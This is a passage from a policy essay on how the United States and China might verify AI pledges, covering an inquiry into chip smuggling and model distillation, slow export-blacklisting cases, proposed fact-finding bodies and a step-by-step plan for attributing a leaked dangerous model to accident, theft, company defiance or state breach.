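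The public evidence justifies investigating the chip charge, and perhaps believing that it is more likely true than false. Such chips are often smuggled, which makes the charge more plausible from the start. Stan cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hundreds of thousands have reached China. The public evidence of distillation is weaker, because comparing the two models' weights would probably not reveal it and Anthropic has not published its records of who queried Fable.

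### Who could have settled the matter

China had made no promise to the United States about chips or distillation, so no treaty body had authority over the case. The charges concerned American export rules and a company's terms of service. The US-China incident channel was not yet working.

That left the accuser to investigate. In July, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it was formally examining whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips, according to The Information (*Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*). The bureau can put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology. Talks about adding Moonshot to the list were preliminary at that point.

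In a similar case, American officials began investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspicions that it was diverting Nvidia chips to China. In 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, inspected a site with Singaporean officials and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They did not add the company to the export blacklist until 23 November 2026. The process took about two years even with Singapore's help, which is too slow for a dispute about an AI model.

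The bureau also did not need to prove that anyone had smuggled a chip. In its filing, the bureau cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is on the same list, called the listing a mistake and promised to use every legal means against it, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. A low standard of proof is defensible for a licensing rule, which is meant to prevent future harm, but it would be a poor basis for declaring that a state had broken its pledge.

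Good evidence does not guarantee a response either. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, an American interagency panel had approved adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Moonshot was not among the seven companies listed in November. A rival could reasonably conclude that the timing of American decisions depends on diplomacy as well as proof, and would be slower to believe the next accusation.

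Thailand was probably the best place to settle the question about the servers there. Thai officials could have visited the data centre, compared the chips' serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and asked who had rented them. Location data could make such checks easier. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. China would hardly accept data from an American company as the only evidence, but a third country could check it against the chips in the data centre.

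A future pledge could name such a fact-finder in advance. The SALT agreements of 1972 had a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed suspected breaches in private. It helped with ambiguous cases but could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because each side had a veto over its conclusions. Two governments might do better to take their questions to a private commission first. If the commission has not agreed within, say, 30 days, a panel of laboratories from third countries would publish the technical facts. The governments would still decide what those facts meant under the pledge.

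### When a suspect model appears online

Suppose that the United States and China have adopted the draft clause against publishing dangerous models, and an anonymous account uploads a large model that looks Chinese. It may be online because of an accident, a theft, a company's defiance of its own government, or a decision by the state. The American government does not know which, but its first steps are the same in all four cases:

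1. **Within hours, preserve the evidence.** Officials download the files, record their fingerprint and ask the hosting site to keep the upload records, which might otherwise disappear as the bank's entry did.
2. **On the first day, ask.** A private message gives China the fingerprint and asks whether it knows the model. Both governments ask the main sites to take it down.
3. **Within a week, test.** Laboratories in both countries check whether the model crosses the danger line, and provenance tests may show which developer's model it comes from. If it is dangerous, software companies start to repair the flaws it can exploit. They should not wait for anyone to establish who was to blame.
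4. **Within a month, decide on the cause.** The developer's records matter most here, and China would have to obtain them.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A wrong setting in the upload records, and a quick report and takedown by the developer | Ask for better procedures, without penalties for a first case |
| Theft | Signs of an intrusion from before the upload, and a report within the 72 hours the clause allows | Hunt for the thief together, and check the developer's security |
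| Private defiance | A licence, publicity or paying customers, and an earlier government order to hold the model back | Set a deadline for the home state to punish the company |
| State breach | An official approval or instruction, or a refusal to investigate | Suspend matching obligations, impose sanctions or withdraw |

Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu. Within days the French developer Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model, and said that the copy carried a watermark. Developers could take a similar precaution by giving each authorised recipient a slightly different version, so that investigators can trace a leaked file to the recipient's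 copy. This would not prove that the recipient leaked the file, since a thief may have taken it.

A government could stage the theft of a model and report it on time, so investigators should ask for the developer's original access logs and, if possible, have outside experts examine the machines. They should also ask who gained from it. A genuine theft usually embarrasses the developer, so it would be suspicious if the company had a paid service for the model ready on the same day.

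Whether a company's defiance puts its home state in breach depends on how the pledge is written. Under general international law, a state is usually responsible for a private company's act only if it directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the act as its own. The draft clause is stricter, because each party promises to prevent publication. If a company publishes anyway, its home state has broken the pledge, but much less seriously than if it had ordered the release. The response should be milder in that case, or a government that had honestly tried to stop a company would have no reason to admit that it had failed.

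Proof that a government ordered a release may never emerge, but its conduct afterwards is easier to observe. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that Iran was not at first directly responsible for the students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, although it had failed to protect the building. The court treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the point when the country's leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages. A pledge could adopt a similar rule with a fixed deadline. If, within 60 days, the home government takes down the copies within its reach, opens the developer's records and penalises the company, the other side would treat the release as private defiance. If the government does none of these things, the other side may treat the release as a state breach without proof that the government ordered it.
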